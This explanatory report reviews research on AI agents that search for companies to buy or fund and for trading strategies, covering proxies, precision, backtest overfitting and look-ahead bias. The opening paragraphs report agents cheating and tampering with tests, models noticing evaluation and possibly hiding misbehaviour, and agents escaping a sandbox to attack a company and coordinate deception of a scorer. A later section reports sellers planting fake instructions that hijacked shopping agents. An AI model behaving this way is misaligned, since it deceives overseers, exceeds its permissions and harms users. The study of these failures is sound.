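One objection to this evidence is that researchers design these tests to tempt agents. A vending machine test with no police, or a task with a planted shortcut, may reveal little about an agent that looks for companies. Models may also realise that they are being tested. The replication of METR's work found signs of this in o3, and METR saw it in GPT-5.6 Sol. A model might cheat more than it would in real work if it thinks nothing is at stake, or less if it thinks it is being inspected.

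Some evidence comes from ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, 45 as tampering with tests and 1,566 as overeagerness. It rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many tasks went without incident, so we can't use them to estimate how common such incidents are. They probably undercount cheating in particular, because users tend to notice a deleted file sooner than a fake result.

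Agents can also cause harm outside a test. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

The claim that newer models cheat less has better support. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% also looks very different from METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol a few months earlier, although the two tests aren't directly comparable. Developers can evidently reduce cheating a great deal, but new models don't automatically cheat less, since GPT-5.6 Sol was itself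 new in June.

Even a low rate of cheating also makes it likely that an agent will cheat at some point over many tasks. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. Most of a buyer's tasks would give agents less incentive to cheat than Gray Swan's, so the real chance should be lower, unless the agents share their work and copy each other.

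METR is also cautious about low rates because a model may have learned to avoid detection. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect such problems, and it would worry if later models misbehaved much less. METR says that tests before release cannot settle whether a model is hiding misbehaviour without deep access to the developer's systems. No evidence here shows that GPT-6.2 Astra hides its cheating.

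## What happens when agents search for companies to buy or fund?

An agent can recommend the laundry without cheating, just by applying the buyer's criteria, which don't mention customers. Professional investors now use agents for similar searches, and researchers have compared some of these agents' choices with what later happened to the companies.

### From criteria to a ranked list

A deal-search agent usually works in five steps. In each one, it relies on something easier to observe than what the investor wants to know.

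| Step | What the agent does for our buyer | Where a proxy enters |
|---|---|---|
| Write queries | Turns "a stable local business" into search terms and filters | Phrases that sellers use, such as "recurring revenue", stand in for stability |
| Collect candidates | Searches listings, registries and news | Companies with a public trace stand in for companies an owner would sell |
| Check criteria | Looks for evidence that each company qualifies | A seller's statement stands in for the fact |
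| Merge duplicates | Works out which listings describe the same company | Similar names and addresses stand in for identity |
| Rank | Scores the companies that remain | The score stands in for the buyer's informed judgment |

Errors in the first two steps are the hardest to notice. For example, an agent may leave out a company because its owner has told only her accountant that she wants to sell, and no later check can add the company back.

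The main difficulty in the third step is missing data. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (Alexandrou and Pramatari, 2026) describes a system in use at a Greek venture capital fund. One agent picks reliable sources for a company's industry, and others use them to study its market and competitors. The system also downloads official accounts from the Greek business registry and extracts figures such as revenue and liabilities. If neither the registry nor commercial databases have the accounts, the system writes "Not Found" in its report instead of giving an estimate. This stops a guessed figure from raising a badly documented company's ranking. But another agent scores each company's "attractiveness" on market timing and product differentiation, and Alexandrou and Pramatari report no test of whether high-scoring companies do well.

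When several companies meet every criterion, a language model will choose between them according to its own preferences. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels that differed in price, star rating, reviews and other features. On identical choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Five of the weaker models mostly took whichever hotel came first. Kireyev estimates that GPT-5.4 would pay $107 a night for one more point in guest reviews, while GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model from the same family, would pay $500. If a buyer never says how much an hour is worth, the agent may therefore use the model's own valuation, which could change when a developer switches to a cheaper version.

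Developers also need a standard for judging an agent's choices, and past decisions are often the most convenient one. *PARTNERMAS* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that shortlists partners for a venture investment. In 140 past deals, the team's shortlists included 70.9% of the investors who had actually joined, compared with 61.5% for the best single model. Each shortlist held a third of the candidates, so a random one would have included about 33%. But this measure rewards agreement with past choices, whether or not they were good, so an agent that chose a better partner over one who had joined would score lower.

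### A search for experimental drugs

Large drug companies get most of their new drugs from outside, often by buying or licensing them from smaller firms. Many of these drugs are first reported in Chinese, Korean or other local-language news, where an American investor may miss them. In *Hunt Globally*, Vinogradov, Vinogradova and colleagues (2026) built an agent to find these drugs. Most of the researchers work for Bioptic, the company that sells the agent.

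The Bioptic agent repeats four steps:

1. Investigator agents search the web, one in English and one in Chinese, and return candidate drugs.
2. A validator splits the investor's query into separate criteria and looks for evidence that each candidate meets them.
3. Another agent merges duplicates, since one drug may have a code name, a brand name and several spellings.
4. A coach reviews the searches so far and the reasons why candidates failed, then proposes three narrower directions to explore.

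These directions form a branching tree. To decide which branch to follow, the agent gives each one a reward:

reward = (share of candidates that pass the validator) × (number of new drugs found).

It also adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. Suppose one branch returns ten candidates, and eight of them pass and are new. Its reward is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. A branch that returns a single new drug earns at most 1, however good an investment the drug is, because the agent's objective is to find as many matches as possible.

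Testing such an agent is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the right answers. The researchers started with drugs and worked back to queries, because a list made by searching for answers to each query would have contained only drugs that their own search could find. They collected 1,255 candidate drugs from news sources in ten regions and kept 798 after checking them. For the final set, they favoured drugs with little coverage in English.

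They also gathered 48 real queries from investors, sorted them by purpose and difficulty, and turned them into templates. A language model then filled in a template so that a known drug was one of the correct answers, without revealing its name. One query was for every drug that targets the protein LAT1, at any stage of development. Human experts checked and edited the queries, and the final test used 22 of them.

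Vinogradov and colleagues measured *recall* as the share of queries for which an agent's list included the known drug. *Precision* was the share of all listed drugs that met the query, according to an LLM judge. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high.

| Agent | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioptic agent | 73.0% | 87.7% | 79.7% |
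| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 63.6% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 54.5% | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.4% | 64.8% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 68.3% | 28.7% |

The Bioptic agent's investigators run on GPT-5.2, so the search procedure matters a great deal. Telling GPT-5.2 to keep looking for more drugs also helped, but the gains stopped much earlier than the full agent's. The gains also stopped much earlier for a version with neither the tree nor the separate Chinese search, even though it ran 50 investigators and the full agent ran 20.

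The lead over the best general system is less secure than the F1 scores suggest. Across the 22 queries, the difference in recall is about 16 known drugs against 14. Most of the lead comes from precision, which depends on the judge. The researchers tuned the judge by having it debate a second model, and its verdicts matched the outcomes of these debates on 87% of 57 query–drug pairs. Experts then agreed with 88% of the matches it had accepted, which is reasonable, but they did not review the drugs it had rejected.

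The Bioptic agent also removes every candidate that its own validator rejects. The researchers used the same validator to check the test queries, and they also developed the judge. Some of the agent's precision may therefore come from the validator and the judge classifying borderline cases the same way. A test by an outside group would show whether it does.

A perfect F1 score would mean only that the agent had found every drug that fits the query and no others. The investor still wouldn't know which drug works, whether its owner would sell, or what price would be fair. A drug company with a team of specialists can answer those questions itself, so a complete list is very useful to it. Our buyer has time to look at perhaps five companies, and cares much more about which five come first than about whether the list is complete.

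### Predicting which founders will succeed

To put the best companies first, an agent has to predict which will succeed. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict a start-up's success from its industry and its founder's education, jobs and earlier companies. The dataset contains 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018.

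A model could score well on this test by recognising famous founders instead of predicting their success. When Chen and colleagues hid only the names, a model with web access identified 77% of a sample of 300 successful founders. Removing employers, universities, places and dates as well reduced this to 15%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 39.6% on the main measure with only the names hidden, but 20.9% on the anonymised profiles. A test on recognisable companies may therefore partly measure how much a model has memorised about them.

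A founder counts as successful if their company sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than that from investors. Chen and colleagues put the real success rate at 1.9% for start-ups at this stage, 3.2% for those backed by the start-up programme Y Combinator, and 5.6% for those backed by top-tier venture funds, which is 2.9 times the base rate. The dataset has a higher success rate, 9%, because a test with as few successes as in reality would have been unreliable.

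The main measure is F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. These are the results for seven of the nine models tested in 2025, starting with the highest precision:

| Model | F0.5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.8% | 59.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 16.2% | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| o3 | 20.9% | 42.4% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.1% | 37.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 25.1% | 29.1% | 16.2% |
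| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.1% | 17.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 12.6% | 69.1% |

GPT-4o's picks succeeded 3.2 times as often as the average founder in the dataset, which looks slightly better than the top funds' 2.9. Chen and colleagues conclude that several models outperform leading investors, but warn that these multiples may not hold at the real success rate. The difference in rates may not be the main problem, because if GPT-4o picked the same shares of successful and unsuccessful founders in a population with a 1.9% success rate, about 7.4% of its picks would succeed, or 3.9 times the base rate.

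A bigger problem is that the models and the funds chose from different sets of companies. A fund can invest only in companies that it hears about and that accept its money. Picking successes may also be easier in the dataset than in real life. Its failures are companies that had no sale, stock market listing or substantial further funding within eight years. A company that sold for $100 million therefore seems to count as neither a success nor a failure, and leaving out such companies would make the successes easier to spot.

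The definition of success is itself a proxy for what investors want. A company that raised $600 million and then collapsed counts as a success, but one that raised $2 million and sold for $400 million does not, even though it probably made its early investors much richer.

Newer results suggest that founders' careers contain limited information. The statistical model in *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026) scored 30.3% on its validation data and between 27.1% and 29.4% on three private test sets. A simple rule based on whether the founder had already sold a company or taken one public scored 28.9% on the validation data, so the other features added little. Features extracted by a language model made no measurable difference. The paper also cites a leaderboard entry at 34.0%, which is better than GPT-4o's score but not a major advance.

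*From Ideas to Actions* (2026) reports a similar limit for a system that helps venture investors screen companies using public data. A language model alone scored only 1.7 points above random guessing on F0.5. The full system, which also retrieved evidence, scored 37.5 points above a random reference. The developers then tried 46 extensions. None clearly helped, and several made the results much worse. When they replaced the evidence with realistic noise, the scoring rule did no better than chance, so a more elaborate formula can't make up for evidence that doesn't predict success.

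### Scoring the arguments for and against

Perhaps a model needs to know more about the company. In *DIALECTIC*, Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) tested a system that researches a start-up's team, product and market, then imitates an investment committee. One agent writes arguments for and against investing, and another criticises them. A third scores each argument's persuasiveness on 14 criteria, and a fourth rewrites the arguments to improve them. After several rounds, the system adds up the scores of the best arguments on each side. Its decision score is the total for investing minus the total against, adjusted by a threshold the investor can set. The system therefore uses the persuasiveness of the arguments as a proxy for the quality of the company.

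Bae and colleagues tested this on 259 mostly European start-ups that five venture funds had put on their watchlists in 2021. They tried to give the system only information from before each company's first funding round. They counted a start-up as successful if, by September 2025, it had raised a series A round (usually the first large investment after the initial funding) or a later round. A quarter of the start-ups met this standard.

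They used half the companies to choose the system's settings and the other half to test it. On the test half, its average precision across all possible cut-offs was 0.242. A random ranking would score about 0.25, so the ranking as a whole was no better than chance. The underlying model, GPT-5 mini, may even have had information about how some of the companies turned out, since the system gave it their names.

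Bae and colleagues nevertheless report that the system matched the funds' precision at the top of its ranking. The funds had backed only six of the 259 companies, and two of those six succeeded. Someone who picked six at random would have found at least two successes 47% of the time, so the backtest can't show that the funds had any skill, or that the system equalled it.

As the system refined its arguments, their quality scores rose with each round, but its predictions improved for only two rounds and then got worse. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern when they optimised answers for a reward model's score. The decline could be due to chance, since this half of the data had only about 32 successful companies. Even so, an investor should not assume that a more convincing memo describes a better company.

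### Why precision misleads when returns are skewed

All of these tests measure how often a pick succeeds, but an investor cares how much money comes back. Suppose two agents each choose ten companies, the investor puts the same amount into each company, and every company that isn't a winner returns nothing.

| | Winners | Precision | Return on each winner | Total return on ten stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
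| First agent | 3 | 30% | 3 times the stake | 9 stakes |
| Second agent | 1 | 10% | 50 times the stake | 50 stakes |

The first agent loses a tenth of the money. The second makes five times the original investment with a third of the precision.

For a fund with many investments, a better objective is the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. A company with a 30% chance of returning three times the stake has an expected return of 0.9 times the stake, while one with a 5% chance of returning 50 times the stake has an expected return of 2.5 times. An agent that tries to be right as often as possible will choose the first company.

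VCBench's $500 million threshold reduces this problem by ignoring small successes, but it treats a company worth $500 million the same as one worth $50 billion. DIALECTIC's definition doesn't distinguish between successes, so a company that barely raised a Series A counts as much as one that becomes a global giant.

Chen and colleagues chose a measure that favours precision because they think a bad pick is worse than a missed one. Bae and colleagues argue that missing a strong company is worse than reviewing a weak one. Both can be right because they describe different decisions. A bad pick wastes an hour of an analyst's time if the agent is screening companies for a person to review, but it can lose the whole stake if the agent decides where the money goes. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision in VCBench but missed 97% of the successful founders, so it would be a poor choice for the first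 screening.

Expected return depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate, and small errors matter when the possible return is huge. If the 5% chance is really 1%, the expected return is half the stake instead of 2.5 times the stake. Expected return also suits only investors who can spread their money widely. An investor with ten independent stakes, each with a 10% chance of returning 50 times the money, has a 35% chance of getting nothing back. With a hundred such stakes, that chance is almost zero.

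Our buyer will own one company, bought with a bank loan, so a 90% chance of losing everything would be unacceptable whatever the average return. They need precision closer to the first agent's, so the same ranking of companies can't serve both this buyer and a venture fund.

### How founders and sellers respond

Founders and sellers can also change what they present to suit whoever screens it. Stanislavova (2026), in *AI Pitch Decks*, wrote that venture capitalists face a "sea of sameness" because so many founders now use AI to write their decks, the slides they show investors. Brodzinski (2026), in *AI in Communication*, heard the same theme at Bits & Pretzels, a large start-up event, and argues that using AI as a shortcut is the fastest way to get ignored. According to Robbins (2026), in *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop*, investors have begun to screen founders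 by how they use AI in emails and decks.

A polished deck used to be weak evidence that a founder was competent and willing to work, and it is even weaker now that anyone can produce one in minutes with AI. But screening out decks that sound like AI replaces one proxy with another. It will reject some good founders who used a model because they write poor English, and other founders will learn to ask the model for a less polished style.

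When the reader is an agent, researchers can measure the effect of wording directly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose from pages of eight products. Another AI then rewrote one product's description to appeal to the model, with instructions not to invent features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one phone case gained 23.6 points. Each seller had only one attempt, but a real seller could keep trying.

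A product's position on the page also affected how often the models chose it. All three chose products in the top row more often, but they differed in which columns they favoured. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced this bias, and it remained when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. An "Overall Pick" badge from the platform raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A listing site that sold such badges to brokers could therefore influence which companies many buyers' agents recommend.

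Speed of response can matter more than wording or position. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for simulated customers contacted agents for restaurants and contractors, received offers and paid for one. The customers' agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable as offering better quality. A customer whose agent accepts the first offer loses out whenever a better one arrives later. The order of the search results made little difference to the strongest models, unlike in Allouah and colleagues' study.

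Giving these agents more options also made their customers worse off. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A wider search always found a better company in the earlier examples with normally distributed errors, but those examples assumed that the agent compared everything it found. Most of the models in this market contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. An agent that reports searching 10,000 listings may have seriously considered only a handful.

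Some of the simulated businesses tried to deceive the agents with fake awards, invented reviews or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much more vulnerable, and some of the fake instructions diverted all of these models' payments to the dishonest business. Stronger models may keep getting better at spotting such tricks, but it will be harder to defend against a truthful description that a seller has tested on the same model. The laundry's seller could try a dozen accurate accounts of the hospital contract and publish the one that buyers' agents score highest.

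## What happens when agents search for trading strategies?

Someone who buys a company may wait years to learn whether it was a good choice. A trading strategy seems much easier to judge, because an agent can apply its rules to old prices and work out in seconds how much money they would have made. Traders call this simulation a *backtest*.

Suppose our buyer, while still looking for a company, asks an agent to invest $100,000 of savings using "a steady strategy that beats the market". The agent can write a strategy, backtest it, change it and try again hundreds of times overnight. The agent's proxy is the backtest result, but the buyer cares about what the strategy will earn from tomorrow.

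### The Sharpe ratio and the trial count

An agent that ranked strategies by past profit alone would tend to pick one that had gambled heavily and won. Researchers usually rank them by the *Sharpe ratio* instead:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on cash) / standard deviation of returns

A strategy that beats cash by 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6. The ratio suits a buyer who wants steady returns, but it can mislead. For example, a strategy that sells insurance against market crashes earns a small premium every month, so its Sharpe ratio is excellent until the first crash causes a large loss.

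A strategy can also look good by luck. The measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy averages zero, but over a five-year backtest it has a standard deviation of about 0.45 (one divided by the square root of the number of years). An agent that tries many worthless strategies will find some that look good. This is the optimiser's curse again, and finance has a standard correction for it that depends on the *trial count*, the number of strategies the agent tested before reporting its best one.

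Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced this correction. It starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would have on average:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The part in square brackets approximates the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 2.5 for 100 trials and 3.9 for 10,000, so the threshold rises with the number of trials because the best result of more attempts tends to be higher by chance alone.

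The *deflated Sharpe ratio* (DSR) then measures how clearly the winner beats that threshold:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1) × SR²/4)]

T is the number of returns in the backtest (one per trading day, for example), and both Sharpe ratios are for a single period of that length. The skewness s and kurtosis k describe how lopsided the returns are and how often they take extreme values. They lower the score of a strategy like selling crash insurance, provided the backtest includes some of its large losses. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the usual pass mark is 0.95.

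The table applies both formulas to a five-year backtest with normally distributed returns, if the trials vary only by luck.

| Strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio expected from luck | Sharpe ratio needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.87 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 2.46 |

A Sharpe ratio of 1.5 passes easily if the agent tried one strategy, passes narrowly if it tried ten, and fails if it tried 100. The buyer can't judge the result without knowing how many strategies the agent tried. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) describes a related method, which reduces a reported Sharpe ratio by a "haircut" to allow for multiple tests.

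### An agent that counts its own trials

An agent may run dozens of backtests before its user sees any results. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, therefore built an agent that automatically records every strategy it tests. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1, had to combine approved building blocks, such as recent price changes and trading volume, rather than write code. None of these building blocks contained future information.

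The agent proposed 100 strategies for large American stocks, guided by hints such as "momentum" or "low volatility". All but one were valid, and a few comparison strategies brought the trial count to 102. The agent could see results only for 2017 to 2021. Gencay then tested the agent's best strategy on 2022 to 2025, subtracting realistic trading costs.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Total return, 2022–2025 |
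|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's best | 1.69 | 0.18 | 4.7% |
| Buy and hold all the stocks equally | 1.15 | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Buy and hold an S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.67 | 51.5% |
| Random portfolio | 0.06 | −0.09 | −1.0% |

For 102 trials, the threshold was 1.21. The agent's best strategy beat it by 0.48, or about 1.07 standard errors over five years (0.48 × √5). This gives a deflated score of 0.86, short of 0.95. If the agent had tried only this strategy, the score would have been above 0.999.

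However, whether the strategy passes depends on how we count the trials. The formula treats them as independent, but the agent's proposals used only 22 different combinations of features. With a trial count of 22 and the same variance, the threshold would fall to about 0.93 and the strategy would just pass, at about 0.96. The right count is probably between 22 and the full number of trials, since strategies with the same features could still differ in their settings. The later data are therefore more convincing than the deflated score, but they are also uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval for the later Sharpe ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14.

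Gencay repeated the search with Claude Sonnet 5, and the Sharpe ratio of its best strategy fell from 0.44 to −0.33. In five shorter searches with GPT-4.1, the winning strategies all made money in the later period, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed the deflated test. They did about as well as holding all the stocks.

Failing such a test doesn't prove that a strategy is worthless, since even buy-and-hold would fail on four years of data. The strength of the evidence grows with the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of new data to reach conventional significance.

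For a fairer test, Gencay used 39 funds that covered shares, bonds, gold, currencies and other assets. The agent searched for strategies using data from 2007 to 2016, and Gencay tested the result on a later nine-year period. Gencay certified a strategy if the 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio in the later period was entirely above zero. The S&P 500 fund passed with a ratio of 0.85, and equal holdings of all 39 funds passed with 0.71. The agent's strategy lost 21%, while a random portfolio gained 23%. A profit on new data therefore proves little by itself.

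The method can therefore approve a strategy, but it approved only passive ones, which nobody had to search for. A trend-following strategy that was well supported by earlier research gained 55% and was still not approved. We would know more about the method if Gencay had also planted a strategy with a modest, genuine advantage and measured how often it passed.

Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second, and its deflated score was 1.00, the maximum. Deflating the score corrects for luck in choosing a winner, but this strategy scored well because it used information that no trader could have had, and it had the same advantage in the new data.

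### How future information gets into a backtest

Nobody would believe a Sharpe ratio of 35, but smaller leaks of future information produce believable results. Researchers call such leaks *look-ahead*. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the only mistake is matching news to prices by date. If a company publishes good results at 16:05, the headline is paired with that day's closing price, which the market set at 16:00. A backtest that trades at the close then buys on news that was published five minutes later.

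Wang tested a rule that buys a company's shares after headlines about results above forecasts or an improved outlook, and bets against the company after headlines about the opposite. The rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026 when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when the test used exact publication times and traded at the next opening price.

A language model can also have memorised the price movements it is asked to predict. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. The rank correlation between its answers and the real movements was 0.69, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. But when the model was given market data, adding the real company names did not improve its forecasts. Memorisation doesn't affect every test, which makes its effect hard to predict.

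A user can bring these memories out by explaining what they want. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and rate the sentiment from −1 to 1. One version of the prompt added a sentence telling the model that the score would later help to predict stock returns. Everything else was the same.

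The researchers then simulated buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores each month and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

| Prompt | Monthly return before the training cutoff | Monthly return after it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated | 1.552% | 2.269% |
| Purpose not stated | 1.069% | 2.239% |

Stating the purpose added almost half a percentage point a month in the period when the model could have known the outcomes, and almost nothing afterwards. If stating the purpose had helped the model read the transcripts better, the gain should have continued. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5.

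They also found a clear example in GPT-5's written reasoning about First Republic, an American bank that failed on May 1, 2023. The model had to rate the bank's sentiment for April. It gave the cautiously optimistic transcript 0.3 when it wasn't told the purpose, but when it was told, it mentioned the coming failure and gave −0.55.

Leaving out the sentence that states the purpose may not be enough, because discussing whether sentiment predicts returns earlier in the same conversation had nearly the same effect. When the prompt stated the purpose but told the model to check its reasoning for hindsight, the bias fell by only about 45%. The deflated Sharpe ratio can't correct this bias either, since it appears even in a single trial.

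An agent usually does better when it knows why its user wants something. But if the buyer's agent has a model measure sentiment and then backtests the result, that model should not know what the measurement is for.

### Skill or market exposure?

A strategy can also look good because the market rose. *Beta* measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. *Alpha* is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio's exposure to the market and to common styles, such as growth stocks, would have earned. The buyer can get beta cheaply from an index fund, so an agent has to produce alpha to be worth paying for.

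Wang had six models trade 56 large American stocks in three periods: a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Every five trading days, each agent read prices and news and decided what to buy or sell. None of the 91 runs had statistically significant alpha. Market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. When Wang replaced each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same industry sector, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where chance would give 50.

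A single run covers only about a year, so its alpha would have to be around 14% to be statistically significant. The average alpha across all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to 0.1%), so agents like these are very unlikely to make large gains from stock picking. But they had only public information and a general prompt, and an agent with better data might do better.

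The agents favoured stocks with good news, but two of the models did no worse without any headlines. In 2020 the agents mistimed the crash. They cut their average share in stocks from 69% at the peak to 14% at the bottom, then missed much of the recovery. Two runs of the same model differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A user who compares two agents by one run each could easily pick the worse one.

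Most published research doesn't settle these questions. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, examined 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which included a trading test. Among these 75:

- 51% did not subtract any trading costs.
- The median test lasted 12 months.
- 9% corrected their results for multiple trials.
- 23 papers gave a trial count, but 13 of those counted repeated runs of one strategy, which says nothing about how many strategies the researchers tried.

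In 51 of the papers, the test data may have overlapped with the model's training data, and 50 of these did not adequately control for this. With a 12-month test, a strategy needs a Sharpe ratio of about 2 to reach conventional significance, even if it is the only one tried. Among the 13 papers that gave a usable figure in their abstract or conclusion, the median Sharpe ratio was 2.0.

Zhang fixed the questions and the analysis before reading the papers, and two of his five predictions held. One of the failed predictions was that fewer than 10% of papers would report a trial count or a corrected result, when 40% did. The papers came from one curated collection, language models classified them, and Zhang sells research tools in this area, but he has published the data for others to check.

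A second test on new data may not be enough if the search has been long. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes an options strategy that a language model proposed in its thirteenth run. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 on the data used for the search and 3.34 on a separate validation period. On a final period, whose data the system could open only once, the ratio was 0.26.

### Does the agent trade the strategy the user described?

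If the buyer describes a strategy in detail instead of asking for one that beats the market, the agent has to turn that description into a program. *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) tested how accurately models do this. The researchers generated 800 programs, each with a strategy for trading bitcoin, had a language model describe each one in traders' slang, and asked other models to recreate the program from the description. They then ran each original and its recreation on the same prices and compared their positions every 15 minutes.

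Claude Opus 5.5 tried 200 of the tasks and matched the original program exactly on 57.5% of them. On another 27.5%, its program ran normally but held a different position from the original in more than a tenth of the periods when either program was trading. GPT-5.4 mini matched the original exactly on only 8.5% of the same tasks.

Such errors are easy to miss. Suppose the buyer wants to sell if a price falls 5% below what they paid. A faulty program might measure the 5% from the latest price each time it runs, so in a slow decline the limit keeps moving down and the program never sells. The backtest still produces a plausible profit curve, but for a strategy the buyer did not ask for.

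Having another model read the code did not catch the faulty programs. *QuantCode-Bench* (2026), an earlier test of models that write trading programs, uses an LLM judge to decide whether the code matches the description. The MintEval researchers gave this judge all 200 of Opus 5.5's programs, and it accepted every one, including the 55 that traded differently. It rejected all seven programs that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong strategy, so it could recognise a different strategy but not a faulty version of the right one. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, and a newer model might catch more.

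Models do better with simple limits. In one experiment with trading agents, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or hostile. The average share of its portfolio in stocks fell by 30 percentage points, with a drop in all six comparisons, but the rule did not improve its choice of stocks.

*FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models kept limits they had set for themselves, such as a minimum share of cash, while trading cryptocurrency with simulated money. The models kept 94% of the limits overall, but 98% when they proposed no trades and 63% when they did. The 63% understates how well the models kept their limits, because the system's risk controls blocked many of the trades, and an account could miss its target because a blocked trade had left it unchanged. For trades that went through, the rate works out at about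 93%.

An agent can also stay within its limits, report its account correctly and still lose money. In the week that Tian and colleagues compared, all ten models lost money, though seven of them reported their balances and holdings without error.

### What happened to users' instructions in two live systems

The largest record of how agents treat users' instructions comes from Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They work for DX Research Group, which built and ran both systems they describe.

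In the first system, users funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency, and an agent for each account traded 12 speculative coins for 21 days. The second system had 500 to 599 agents over its first ten weeks. They traded contracts that let them borrow to take larger positions, mostly with simulated money. In both systems, users set five sliders from 1 to 5, including ones for risk tolerance and how often to trade, and could also describe a strategy in words.

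In the second system, each extra step on the risk slider raised leverage by 0.425. *Leverage* is the size of a position divided by the money the trader put up, so with leverage of 5, a price fall of about 20% loses all of that money. Agents also tended to follow a specific leverage if the user wrote one in the text. But they did not adjust leverage to market conditions. The median was 5 in both the calmest sixth of trades and the most volatile sixth, where prices varied 5.7 times as much.

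Leverage is a poor proxy for risk because the same leverage is far more dangerous in a volatile market. Somebody who sets a risk slider to 3 is presumably willing to accept a moderate chance of a large loss, but that chance changes with the market's volatility. The median trade lost 0.1% in the calmest group and almost 1% in the most volatile.

The operators tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to state how far the price could move before the exchange closed the position to cover its losses. The agents did this for 45% of new trades but chose the same position sizes. Of the trades with the statement, 5.8% ended in a forced closure, compared with 1.2% of those without it. The statement probably didn't cause this, since agents may have been more likely to write it when they were trading aggressively.

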